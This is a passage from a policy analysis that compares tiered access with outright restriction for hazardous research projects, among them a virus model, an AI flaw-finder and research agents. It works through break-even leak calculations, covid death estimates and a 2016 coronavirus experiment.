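Suppose each of the 16 hazardous projects in that group has its own team of 50 for five years, with *p* at 0.1%. On average, 3.54 of them will leak, but the laboratory gets the benefits of 114 projects that the restriction would have stopped. Tiered access is therefore better if the harm from an average leak is less than the benefit of 32 average projects (114 divided by 3.54).

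The table changes one assumption at a time. A higher break-even figure favours tiered access, and a lower one favours restriction.

| Assumption | Projects gained | Expected leaks | Break-even harm per leak, in average projects' benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 114 | 3.54 | 32 |
| Others get the same results after one year, so later leaks do no extra harm | 114 | 0.78 | 146 |
| Reviewers wrongly stop 1% of harmless projects instead of 10% | 26 | 3.54 | 7 |
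| Security controls halve what each project achieves | Equivalent to 57 | 3.54 | 16 |
| *p* is the highest estimate from Grimes | 114 | 0.95 | 120 |

This calculation leaves out the one ill-intentioned applicant who got through vetting. Counting that person as one more leak would lower the first break-even figure from 32 to 25.

The risk of irreversible harm favours restriction. Maintainers can repair a software flaw after its details leak, which limits the damage even though some victims will already have lost data. Deaths in a pandemic cannot be reversed, and the World Health Organization estimated that covid caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. If a leaked virus model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a comparable pandemic, the leak would cause 15,000 deaths on average. At the break-even figure of 32, the average project would have to save about 470 lives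 to justify that risk, and few research projects could do so.

A restriction also achieves less if others will soon get the same result. This favours running the flaw-finder under tiered access, since open-weight models may be only months behind the companies' tools. This argument applies less to the virus model, because outsiders would need laboratory data that few people have. The research agents are somewhere in between, because several companies are developing them, but a laboratory with much more compute might get results that others could not reach for years.

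A restriction works best when reviewers can judge the hazard beforehand, because they stop fewer harmless projects. In the virus project, they can check what the data measures before anyone trains on it. An experiment can be harder to judge, even after it is finished. The Congressional Research Service describes a study published in 2016 in which researchers put spike proteins from other coronaviruses into a bat virus, and the altered virus infected human cells. Some critics said the 2014 pause should have covered the work. Others replied that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the change had not made it more transmissible. NIH concluded that the pause did not apply.

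The more efficient training algorithm would probably divide reviewers in the same way. They could delay the decision by approving tests on small models first, then allow larger runs only if the efficiency gains were modest. But if the method worked well, the people who ran those tests would already know it.
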